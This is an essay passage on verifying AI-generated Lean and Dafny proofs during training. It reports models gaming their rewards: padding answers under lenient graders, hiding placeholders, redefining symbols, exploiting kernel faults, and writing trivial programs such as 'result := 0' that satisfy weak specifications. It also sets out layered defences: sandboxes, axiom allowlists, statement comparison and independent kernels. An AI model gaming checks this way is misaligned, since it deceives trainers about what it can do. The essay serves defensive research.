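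*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests the effect of a faulty grader more directly. In its experiments, a model gives reasons for its answers, and the researchers can calculate exactly whether each reason matters. They could therefore compare training on the true reward with training on a grader that errs towards acceptance. The lenient grader led to a lower true reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. The model learned to pad its answers, and the padding did not show up in the aggregate accuracy score.

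These results suggest that mistaken acceptances are more dangerous than mistaken rejections. When Lean times out on a correct proof, the model loses some training signal, but it can't earn more reward by causing further timeouts. The model can exploit mistaken acceptances for reward, as happened with Milikic and colleagues' predictor of Lean's verdicts.

### Signs of cheating

The most obvious sign of cheating is a sudden jump in the pass rate, which alerted the LongCat team. A jump can also have an innocent cause, such as a newly learned tactic that works on many theorems. The bigger drawback is that the jump comes late, when cheating is already common. A team can detect cheating sooner by running a stricter check on a sample of accepted proofs at every step. If 1% of accepted proofs are cheats, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

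Researchers should also look for short, nearly identical proofs of unrelated theorems, since the same trick often works with little change. Length alone is a poor sign of cheating, because valid proofs can be very short and the agent in *Gaia2* cheated with complex strings. Repetition is a better sign, especially when the repeated element has little to do with the problem. DeepSeek's smaller model used cardinal numbers in problems about finite matrices and polynomials, where a mathematician would have little reason to mention them.

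Results that don't fit the usual pattern are also worth checking. With 1,024 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's smaller model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly but only 11 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first helped the same model on miniF2F and ProofNet, and it raised the larger model's PutnamBench score from 16 to 49. Bodla and Yang recommend auditing any model whose score rises unusually sharply when the model is combined with a search program.

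The clearest evidence of cheating is an accepted proof of a statement known to be false. A team can collect such statements from earlier disproofs, like those that AlphaProof produces during training, and include some in its regular tests. *ProofGate*, a package for auditing Lean provers, also searches for counterexamples. But false statements reveal a trick only if the trick works on them. In Bodla and Yang's audit, the suspicious pattern appeared in attempts at only one of 200 problems on a physics benchmark, and none of those attempts compiled. The false statements should therefore cover the same topics as the training theorems. They should not count toward the reward, because otherwise the model would be rewarded for proving them.

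## Making the verdict trustworthy

LongCat-Flash-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got credit for false proofs because their harnesses relied on a few simple checks. A more careful harness adds more checks, each of which catches something the rest miss. Lean's manual describes several. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This rule makes sense for training even if the model has no intentions.

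### Before Lean runs

A builder should start by putting the theorem where the model can't edit it. With *Comparator*, a checking tool from the Lean FRO (the nonprofit that develops Lean), the person who sets the problem writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The model writes a solution file, which repeats the theorem and proves it. A settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms their proofs may use.

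This requires no extra human work for each proof, because somebody writes the statement only once. The model must also not be able to change the files that the challenge imports or the project's build settings. The solution should not be compiled in the same place before the check, because its code could alter the challenge. Preventing changes to the statement doesn't help if the statement is wrong, which the next section discusses.

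The next layer is a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the machine. Compiling a Lean file runs the code in it, and that code can do anything the user's account allows. Xena describes using a sandbox for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the computer. Comparator's sandbox lets the solution read files but write only to the project's build folder and to system devices. A sandbox adds little to compile time. However, it doesn't show whether the proof is correct, and it can have security holes, one of which Comparator's instructions include a workaround for.

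The fast verification servers described earlier reuse Lean processes, so they don't sandbox each proof separately. A file that tampered with its process could affect the verdicts on later proofs. A team that uses such a server therefore needs to recheck the accepted proofs in a clean process.

### Placeholders, axioms and compiled code

Searching the file for `sorry` takes almost no time and removes the crudest cheats. Lean's own warning about `sorry` is a little better, but it covers only the theorem itself, not the earlier theorems it cites. Neither check reliably catches a hidden placeholder that a tactic inserts, as in the DeepSeek case.

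Listing the axioms does catch it. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, traces the proof through everything it cites and prints the axioms it depends on. The theorem `both` from the opening section depends on none. Most proofs that use Mathlib need some of Lean's three standard axioms. Any other axiom, such as `sorryAx`, is a reason to reject the proof.

In their audit, Bodla and Yang added this command to every proof that had compiled, then compiled each one again. A harness that adds the command before the first compilation avoids the second. The axiom list doesn't show whether a symbol has been redefined, and because the command runs inside the model's own file, other code there could change what it prints.

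The list also shows which proofs rely on Lean's compiler. To prove that a large number is prime, for example, Lean can have its kernel do the calculation. A much faster method, called native evaluation, compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom that asserts the result. But the proof then depends on the compiler and on any hand-written code that libraries substitute for their official definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that faults in both have produced proofs of False, a proposition from which any statement can be proved.

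A fault of this kind came to light in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the compiled version of this function did not match its logical definition. Native evaluation is unsafe whenever such a mismatch exists.

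A harness should use a list of allowed axioms rather than forbidden ones. Up to Lean 4.28.0, native evaluation always introduced an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29.0, the main tactics that use native evaluation add a separate axiom for each computation, so a harness that searches for the old name will miss them. Allowing only the three standard axioms catches both cases. It also rejects some legitimate proofs, including those by `bv_decide`, a tactic for binary arithmetic described in the manual as generally trustworthy. These rejections matter more for verifying programs than for competition problems.

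### Comparing the compiled statements

Redefined symbols are visible after compilation because Lean replaces every symbol with the definition it stands for. Comparator checks that every definition used in the compiled statement is the same in the challenge and the solution, which would catch a trick like LongCat-Flash-Prover's new meaning for "divides". A theorem that never entered Lean's records, as in the DeepSeek case, also fails the check because the solution contains nothing to compare. Comparing the stored expressions takes little compute.

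The comparison is weaker when a problem requires an answer as well as a proof, because the challenge then has to leave a definition for the model to fill in. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The model must define a proposition P, meant to be either True or False, and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to P. But it can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator checks the definition's type but not whether it answers the question, so a person or another program has to check that.

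### A second check in a clean process

Lean saves its compiled results in `.olean` files. The program `lean4checker` reads these files and sends each theorem through the kernel again. This catches theorems that code in the model's file added to Lean's records without a check, as well as errors in how Lean manages those records, for example when it checks several proofs at once.

*SafeVerify* builds on `lean4checker`. It takes a target file and a submitted file, rechecks both, and confirms that every theorem and definition in the target appears in the submission with the same name and type. It then checks that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. Doing this after the recheck makes it harder for code in the submission to falsify the axiom list. *SafeVerify* also requires definitions to be unchanged unless they depend on `sorry`. This exception includes finished functions that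 call unfinished ones, so the model may rewrite those finished functions too.

PutnamBench's leaderboard has used SafeVerify to verify some submissions. Mistral AI used its own fork of SafeVerify while training Leanstral 1.5. The fork was the final check in the environment where the model edits files and runs commands, since these abilities give a model many opportunities to tamper with the check. In the simpler environment, where the model only submits proofs, Mistral says a proof succeeds if it compiles.

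Both `lean4checker` and SafeVerify work from `.olean` files, and `lean4checker` doesn't validate their format, so a forged file could cause a wrong verdict. Comparator checks proof data exported by a separate program running in a sandbox, so it doesn't load `.olean` files itself. The *Lean Eval* benchmark counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

The kernel's share of the computing time is small. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, or about 8 milliseconds for each of its more than 255,000 proofs. Proofs by language models can be much longer, so this is only a rough guide.

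Rechecking all of Mathlib for every attempt would be far too slow for training. SafeVerify rechecks only the submitted file and assumes its imports are valid. This is reasonable if the team has already checked the library and no submission can alter the stored copy.

Axiom Math's *comparator* documentation page describes the tool as a slower, more thorough alternative to the checking service's usual check. Comparator takes longer because it compiles and exports both files. An example on the page sets limits of 120 seconds and about 4 gigabytes of memory, though a typical short proof presumably needs much less.

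### A kernel written by somebody else

If the official kernel has a fault, running it again will usually repeat the mistake. The last layer is therefore an independently written kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator can run it alongside the official kernel, and a false proof then passes only if both accept it. In the arena, nanoda checks Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, or about 4 milliseconds per proof.

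Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, made this kind of check easier to run by adding the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With the option `--paranoid`, it uses four additional kernels, including nanoda. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might return a wrong answer.

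### The kernel faults of 2026

Lean's developers added these tools after people using AI found several ways, over one summer, to make the kernel accept false proofs. The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean that contained no `sorry`. The disproof was wrong, but both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the fault. The developers posted a fix an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

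The fault concerned nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are stored as a list of trees. In some cases, the kernel discarded part of such a definition without checking that part. Lean's elaborator would normally have caught the error, so the false proof used special code to send the definition directly to the kernel. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel discarded, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The disproof exploited both faults. De Moura reports that Kumar considers the timing a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

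The table lists the confirmed soundness faults in the release notes for the four versions. A dash means that the notes don't mention comparator.

| Fixed in | Kind of fault | Comparator with Lean's kernel | Effect of adding nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Missing check on one kind of definition | Not affected | Not needed |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Unchecked part of a nested data type (the Collatz case) | Affected | Protected, if nanoda was up to date |
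| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Failure to recognize some propositions as propositions | Affected | Protected |
| 4.33.0 | Clash with names the kernel uses internally | Not affected | Not needed |
| 4.33.0 | Fault in the system for organizing files into modules | Not affected | Not needed |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | – | Rejected both known exploits |
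| 4.34.0 | Failure to reject an expression whose type was unclear | – | Also accepted the false proof |
| 4.34.0 | Overflow in a counter used to manage memory | – | Not affected |

Comparator alone protected against three of the eight. Two of these show why the export matters. The fault described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, can be exploited only if hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel. The name clash also did not affect users of comparator, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). The export did not stop the Collatz fault. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

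Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the three faults in version 4.34.0, and he reported them. The notes don't include comparator's results, but the first two faults were in the kernel that it runs, so comparator alone probably would not have stopped them. In the first, the kernel saved its results about which expressions are equal and chained them together, although its equality test doesn't support such chains. An OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for this fault. The third required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and affected only kernels that use Lean's own runtime (the code that supports compiled Lean programs).

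### Does a second kernel help?

De Moura argues that the Collatz case supports using independent kernels, because the false proof needed a separate fault in each to be accepted. He also stresses that Lean's logic was sound and only the program that implements it was faulty. Slides from Lean (2026) add that disagreements between kernels reveal faults that neither would reveal alone.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion. Paulson created Isabelle, where other parts of the program can create theorems only by calling the kernel's rules of inference, so Isabelle doesn't need to store complete proofs for later checking. He considers stored proofs a heavy burden and thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and the checker nanoda missed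 the false Collatz proof. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness faults.

Paulson wrote this in July, and the September faults weaken his argument, since nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality fault. The fault was already known by then, so nanoda only confirmed it. Paulson also overlooks a benefit of stored proofs for training. To protect against code in the model's process, Comparator needs a proof it can export and check elsewhere.

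Still, separately written kernels can share faults. The checker `lean4lean` had the Collatz fault because its developer copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design. In November 2026, six of the 36 checkers in the arena accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. Judging by their names, those six come from four projects. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs, but most of those tests cover known problems.

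Lean's developers have also tried to rule out some faults by proof. Under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, Claude wrote a kernel in Lean called con-leche and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche is therefore consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of False, unless set theory is itself contradictory. Faults in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A proof that passes both kernels is unlikely to have exploited a fault in either compiler. The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, but a fault in that kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof.

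### Training as a search for faults

A training run is more likely than ordinary use to produce proofs that exploit a fault in the checker. STP, the self-play system described earlier, generated 241 million proofs. If one in 10 million exploited a fault in the kernel, a run of that size would contain about 24 such proofs, and reinforcement learning could then make them common.

This is a reason to put nanoda in the reward from the start. Suppose one proof in 10 million would also exploit a fault in nanoda, independently of whether it exploits one in the official kernel. Then only one proof in 100 trillion would exploit both kernels, and a run of this size would almost certainly contain none. If nanoda ran only in occasional audits, the model could first learn to exploit the official kernel and then find a fault in nanoda.

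The calculation is too optimistic for a model that can plan. It might have read reports about both kernels and could deliberately combine their faults, as the Collatz disproof did. According to the release notes, however, the three faults in version 4.34.0 require specially constructed input, which ordinary source code wouldn't produce. Neither the notes nor de Moura's postmortem reports that a prover learned to exploit a kernel fault during training. The known cheats used weaknesses in the harness or in Lean's error reporting, so those weaknesses deserve attention first.

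### What belongs in every reward

Every training reward should use the fixed statement, the sandbox, the search for `sorry`, the list of allowed axioms, the comparison of compiled statements, and a recheck in a clean process. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making the checks in the reward as strict as possible. The slower checks only need to run on proofs that have passed the faster ones.

In the run by Milikic and colleagues, each step of 1,024 attempts took 1,050 seconds with 64 Lean processes. If 600 attempts passed the first check and a full recheck took 10 seconds of processor time each, the rechecks would add about 94 seconds, or 9%, to the step. At 60 seconds each, they would add more than half. A team facing that delay could use a lighter tool like SafeVerify in the reward and run comparator on a random sample.

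The reward should also depend on Nanoda's check where the software versions allow it, since the kernel check itself is so fast. The Collatz fault required code that extends Lean, so for short proofs the harness can reject files that contain such code. This will exclude some legitimate custom tactics and isn't practical for large projects that depend on them.

The remaining kernels are more useful in audits. If con-leche, for example, never affects the reward, training can't teach the model to exploit its particular faults, so a disagreement with the other kernels is a warning. A team should run these audits at regular intervals, after any sudden rise in the pass rate, and on every proof behind a published result. When kernels disagree, the attempt should earn no reward until somebody has looked at it.

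Keeping one version of Lean for a whole project conflicts with installing security fixes. Axiom Math's comparator service supports only Lean 4.21.0, which predates all the fixes in the table. A team that can't upgrade during a run should at least recheck its accepted proofs with a patched kernel after each security release. The recheck should include the proofs saved for supervised fine-tuning, because training on a false proof would also teach the next model to cheat.

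## When the formal statement is not the intended one

The checks described so far can't show whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, Kevin Buzzard's faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, on the Xena blog, allows a, b and c to be 0. This makes the theorem unprovable, so it may waste a prover's time but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Requiring a, b and c to be positive corrects the statement.

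The same oversight can make a theorem trivial instead. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, includes one about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version doesn't exclude n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, from which anything follows. A model can prove this theorem in two lines without any number theory, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

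A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other. A model that earns reward by proving such a theorem is specification hacking, which means validly satisfying a formal statement that is weaker than the intended one or different from it. The model doesn't tamper with the file or the statement, so a harness that checks for tampering won't detect specification hacking of this kind.

### How statements go wrong

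Translators often leave out a hypothesis. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides the size of the group.) The prime 13 works, because the number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one. But the Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. With p = 1, the subgroup that contains only the identity qualifies, and it is always normal.

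A missing hypothesis can also make a theorem false. One CombiBench problem is to show that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different, so they could all coincide and have only one midpoint.

Some omissions are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues prominently feature a linear-algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They consider the condition essential, but the theorem is true without it. The proof only needs every subspace to have a complement, which is true in any vector space given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. Judging formal statements is evidently difficult even for specialists.

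Translators also drop parts of a problem. The sixth problem of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal. A widely used miniF2F version includes only the inequality. A problem from the 1981 Olympiad was to find f(4, 1981) for a recursively defined function f, but the miniF2F version requires only a rule that relates each value of f(4, y) to the next.

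Contradictory hypotheses are easy to write by accident. A CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The translator formalized minimality as the hypothesis that no number smaller than N is a period. Shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 counts as a period and the hypothesis can't hold. A model derived the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem. The benchmark now has a corrected version.

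Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction, division and square roots must return a value for every input of the right type, so 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, 2/0 is 0, and the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers. Another FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10, 17, …, and N contains these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. But in Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so N starts at 5 and is a proper subset of M, the reverse of the relation in the theorem.

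Finally, the original problem may be wrong. One problem in ProverBench swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, and a faithful translation would preserve the error.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. For each risky expression, such as a division, their program tries to prove that the expression is safe, for example that the hypotheses rule out a zero divisor. If it can't, it reports a finding.

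The program reported 4,833 findings in 10,318 problems, including 1,518 divisions by something that might be zero and 796 subtractions that might be cut off at 0. Most findings are only warnings. The researchers examined 55 from ProverBench and judged 42 to be real, meaning that nothing in the problem ruled out the risk. The totals aren't error rates, because the 13 versions overlap heavily and a problem can have several findings.

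For 398 findings, the program produced a computer-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these, 199, are the unsound axioms and uses of `sorry` in ProverBench mentioned earlier. Certified faults are probably a small part of the problem. The seven versions of miniF2F had between 0 and 13 certified faults each, whereas Ospanov and colleagues, who read the problems, found discrepancies in more than half of them. Counting discrepancies is, however, a much looser standard than proving faults.

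Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The researchers corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B could not have solved any of them before the corrections, and afterwards they solved three and two respectively. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, strengthens statements that were too weak, and the provers scored lower on it, though the researchers don't report by how much. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, their effects may partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

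Repairing a benchmark makes its scores harder to interpret. When the Meituan LongCat Team tested its prover, it replaced official statements that it judged inconsistent with the original problems. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the team's own model wrote the replacements. They may well be better than the originals, but the model was then tested partly on statements it had written, and its scores are not strictly comparable with those on the official version.

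### Programs that return zero

The clearest case of specification hacking during training comes from Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026). Tan used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and adapted tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a problem in ordinary language, a formal specification, sometimes helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in.

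Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with a variant of GRPO and eight attempts per task. The reward had three stages:

- 1 if the program built and verified
- 0.1 if it built but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

A program also received 0 if it changed the specification or used a Dafny command that switches off verification. The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430 and ended at 0.539 at step 500.

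The mean reward of 0.581 includes partial credit of 0.1 for each program that built but didn't verify. If a share v verified and every other program built, the mean would be v + 0.1(1 − v), which puts v at about 53%. If none of the others built, v would be about 58%. A fairly small model therefore appeared to have learned to write verified programs for more than half the tasks.

Tan then read some of the programs. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the method took two integers and a list of integers, and the specification required only a nonnegative result. The model wrote a one-line body, `result := 0;`, which satisfies the specification but doesn't solve the problem.

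In another task, the specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function in the same file that computes ab − a − b + 1. The model's program just called the helper. The thesis treats both cases as specification hacking, but a user would get a wrong answer from the first program and the right answer from the second. The second task's specification isn't too weak, but the task is a poor exercise because the file already contains the solution.

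The diagnosis is based on the five validation tasks whose outputs the training program logged. Over the run, these outputs became short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. This is good evidence that specification hacking happened, but five tasks out of 265 are too few to show how much of the reward came from it.

### Filtering the tasks

Later in the thesis, Tan went back to all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, the source of the APPS tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each one from 0 to 3 for its difficulty, for how faithfully the specification expressed the problem, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. Tan kept 1,149 tasks that were reasonably faithful, not trivial and not too revealing. These included only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%). The other APPS tasks failed for various reasons, and Claude may have misjudged some, but the low share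 suggests that the five logged tasks were not unusual.

Training became much harder on the filtered tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The thesis reports this last figure as a pass rate of 9.7%. But a program that built but didn't verify earned 0.1, so a mean reward of 0.097 doesn't prove that any programs verified.

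Tan then gave the model up to four attempts at each task. After each failure, the model's input included its last program and the verifier's error messages. A success on attempt t received a reward of 0.75^(t − 1), or about 0.56 on the third attempt. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of validation tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%.

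The thesis's abstract presents this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%. The comparison is misleading, because the second run used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts, and the two figures measure different things. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the second run is better evidence that training worked. The model didn't learn much about repairing programs, though. Of 90 successes among the logged validation attempts, 87 came on the first try. After a failure, the model often submitted an almost empty program.

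### When a wrong statement does harm

A mistranslated theorem can still be useful for training. Proving the rule for f(4, y) from the 1981 Olympiad takes work, even though the original problem asked for something else. The AlphaProof team kept wrong translations in the training set for this reason. A system that can also disprove statements can learn from the false ones by disproving them.

Trivial statements are worse, but they do limited damage to training if the set of statements is fixed. Once every attempt at a task succeeds by returning 0, the rewards in the group are equal and GRPO gets no further training signal from that task. The task still distorts measurement, because it keeps adding to the average reward. If 40% of the tasks accepted a constant, a model that learned only this trick would average a reward of 0.4, which looks like substantial skill.

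The risk that a model will exploit a faulty statement is greatest when it writes the statement as well as the proof or program, because it can then introduce a fault into every task instead of exploiting only the faults that somebody else left. *Re:Form* reports this problem in models trained to write specifications for existing Dafny code. When the models were rewarded only for valid syntax and successful verification, the share of specifications that verified rose, but the share at least as strong as the reference kept falling because the models had learned to leave out whatever was hard to verify.

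A wrong statement also matters when someone wants to rely on the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalized results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers might assume so. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but Lean has checked only a corollary from the paper.

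All the remedies compare the formal statement with a substitute for what the author meant, such as another model's reading or a reference specification. Each can fail when its substitute differs from that meaning.

### Model judges

A language model is the cheapest substitute for a human reader. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, to compare the original problem with the Lean statement and vote on whether they match. This check is used to filter training data, and the prover can also call it while writing a formal statement. With this check and Lean's syntax check available as tools, the prover produced at least one accepted statement within eight attempts for 97% to 100% of the problems in each of seven benchmarks, compared with 83% to 99% without them.

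These scores are less impressive than they look because the prover could consult the same method that was used to decide which statements were faithful. Some of the gain may come from learning what the judges accept. A comparison with human readers would show how much.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested other judges on 552 questions with known answers, covering six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. With extended reasoning, the judges found 85% to 91% of the errors, but only 24% to 30% of the errors they reported were correct. The second figure understates their accuracy a little, because a judge that noticed a real error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. The judges were best at spotting wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst at spotting errors in a statement's logical structure. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

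Even a judge like this is useful as a filter when statements are plentiful. On these figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors and raised a false alarm on roughly a third of the questions without errors. Suppose a filter had the same rates for whole statements, and 30 of every 100 statements were faulty. It would keep about four faulty statements and 47 sound ones, reducing the faulty share from 30% to 8%. Losing 23 sound statements is acceptable if a program can generate millions more.

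Using the judge as a reward is riskier than using it as a filter. A filter lets some faulty statements through, but rewarding a model for accepted statements can also train it to produce more of the faults that the judge misses.

### Proving the negation or a contradiction

Two mechanical tests need no judgement at all. One tries to prove that the statement is false, and the other tries to prove that its hypotheses contradict each other. For the second test, the program keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`. For the FormalMath problem about divisors, this gives:

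```
theorem vacuity_test (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The proof applies the hypothesis to n = 0 and simplifies the result to 0 = 1. Any statement whose hypotheses lead to a contradiction like this should be removed from the training set.

The checkers built by Ammanamanchi and colleagues do this by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and a few automatic tactics. They found 79 counterexamples across the 13 versions. A trained prover can search much further, and often finds faults even when it isn't set up to look for them. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to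 be trivial.

If the harness is sound, these tests flag only faulty statements, but they miss faulty statements that are true and have consistent hypotheses. The Lean version of the exercise about groups of 312 elements is trivial, yet it passes both tests. The Olympiad inequality without its equality cases also passes. A very short proof of a supposedly hard theorem is a useful warning in such cases, though some hard-looking theorems have short proofs.

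Preventing some mistakes from compiling is better still. By default, Lean can treat an undeclared name in a statement as a new variable, so a translator's typo may silently change the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that Lean reports an error instead.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

The researchers behind *Re:Form* dealt with weak specifications by adding another reward. It compares the model's specification with a reference through two logical conditions, which the Dafny verifier checks:

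1. pre_ref ⇒ pre_model
2. pre_ref ⇒ (post_model ⇒ post_ref)

Here "pre" and "post" are the preconditions and postconditions, and "ref" and "model" mark the reference specification and the model's. The first condition requires the model's specification to cover every input that the reference covers. The second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the output on those inputs as the reference does.

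A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n shows why the method needs all three checks. The reference specification requires n ≥ 0 and guarantees that the result is n(n + 1)/2. If the model's specification guarantees only that the result isn't negative, the second condition fails. If it requires n = 3, the first fails. The model could satisfy both conditions by writing an impossible guarantee, since a false statement implies everything, but the code would then fail ordinary verification.

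Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. On a harder set of programs unlike the training data, reinforcement learning raised the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference by 63.8% relative to supervised fine-tuning alone. For about 8% of the programs, at least one of the model's 128 outputs included a meaningful postcondition missing from the reference.

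The method's weakness is the reference, which Claude wrote. If the reference requires only that the result be nonnegative, a specification with the same requirement earns full reward. The model may write a stronger specification, but this reward doesn't encourage it to.

### Comparing the code with its specification

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference because it compares the specification with the program in both directions. Ordinary verification shows that the program satisfies the specification. In the reverse direction, the verifier takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's output, which would show that the specification allows no other result.

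Their example is a program that returns the larger of two integers a and b, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 2 and b = 3, the program returns 3, but 100 also satisfies the specification. The reverse check therefore fails, which shows that the specification is missing conditions.

Many published specifications fail this check. The pass rate was 76% in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench, which was not designed to have complete specifications. Zeng and colleagues found that 14 of 50 expert-written examples failed, and they could repair only eight of them. These results also weaken the case for rewards that depend on a reference, since the reference may be incomplete too.

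The reverse check can reject a correct specification. For example, a search for a number that appears twice in a list may return either position, so a correct specification should allow both, but the reverse check would reject such a specification.

Passing isn't proof of success either, because the program and the specification can be wrong together. If the program for Cowbell Packing returned 0 and its specification required the result to be 0, the two would match. Zeng and colleagues saw something like this when they asked models to write both parts for new algorithmic problems. GPT-5 scored highest of three commercial models, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem, and its matching pairs often contained simplified programs that didn't solve the problem. The researchers therefore add a step in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm.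 In their experiments, Claude took the user's place, so the result again depended on a model judge.

A theorem has no program to compare it with. The nearest equivalent would be to have two people or models formalize it independently and prove that the two versions imply each other, but both formalizers might misunderstand the theorem in the same way.

### Human reading

Somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right. Zheng and colleagues' estimate for competition problems works out to seven or eight minutes per review. At that rate, one person could review all 672 problems in PutnamBench in about 84 hours, which is little work for a benchmark that many teams use, but reviewing AlphaProof's 80 million training statements would take about 10 million hours.

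For a training set, people can therefore read only a sample. Reading 200 statements would take about 25 hours, and if 5% of the set were faulty, the sample would contain about ten faulty statements. It also helps to read the statements with unexpectedly short proofs, where specification hacking is most likely. Tan's experiment suggests doing this before trusting a reward curve, since reading a handful of outputs changed the interpretation of the whole run.

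A formal statement is much harder to read when it depends on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. This code is needed just to state the conjecture and includes no proof of it.

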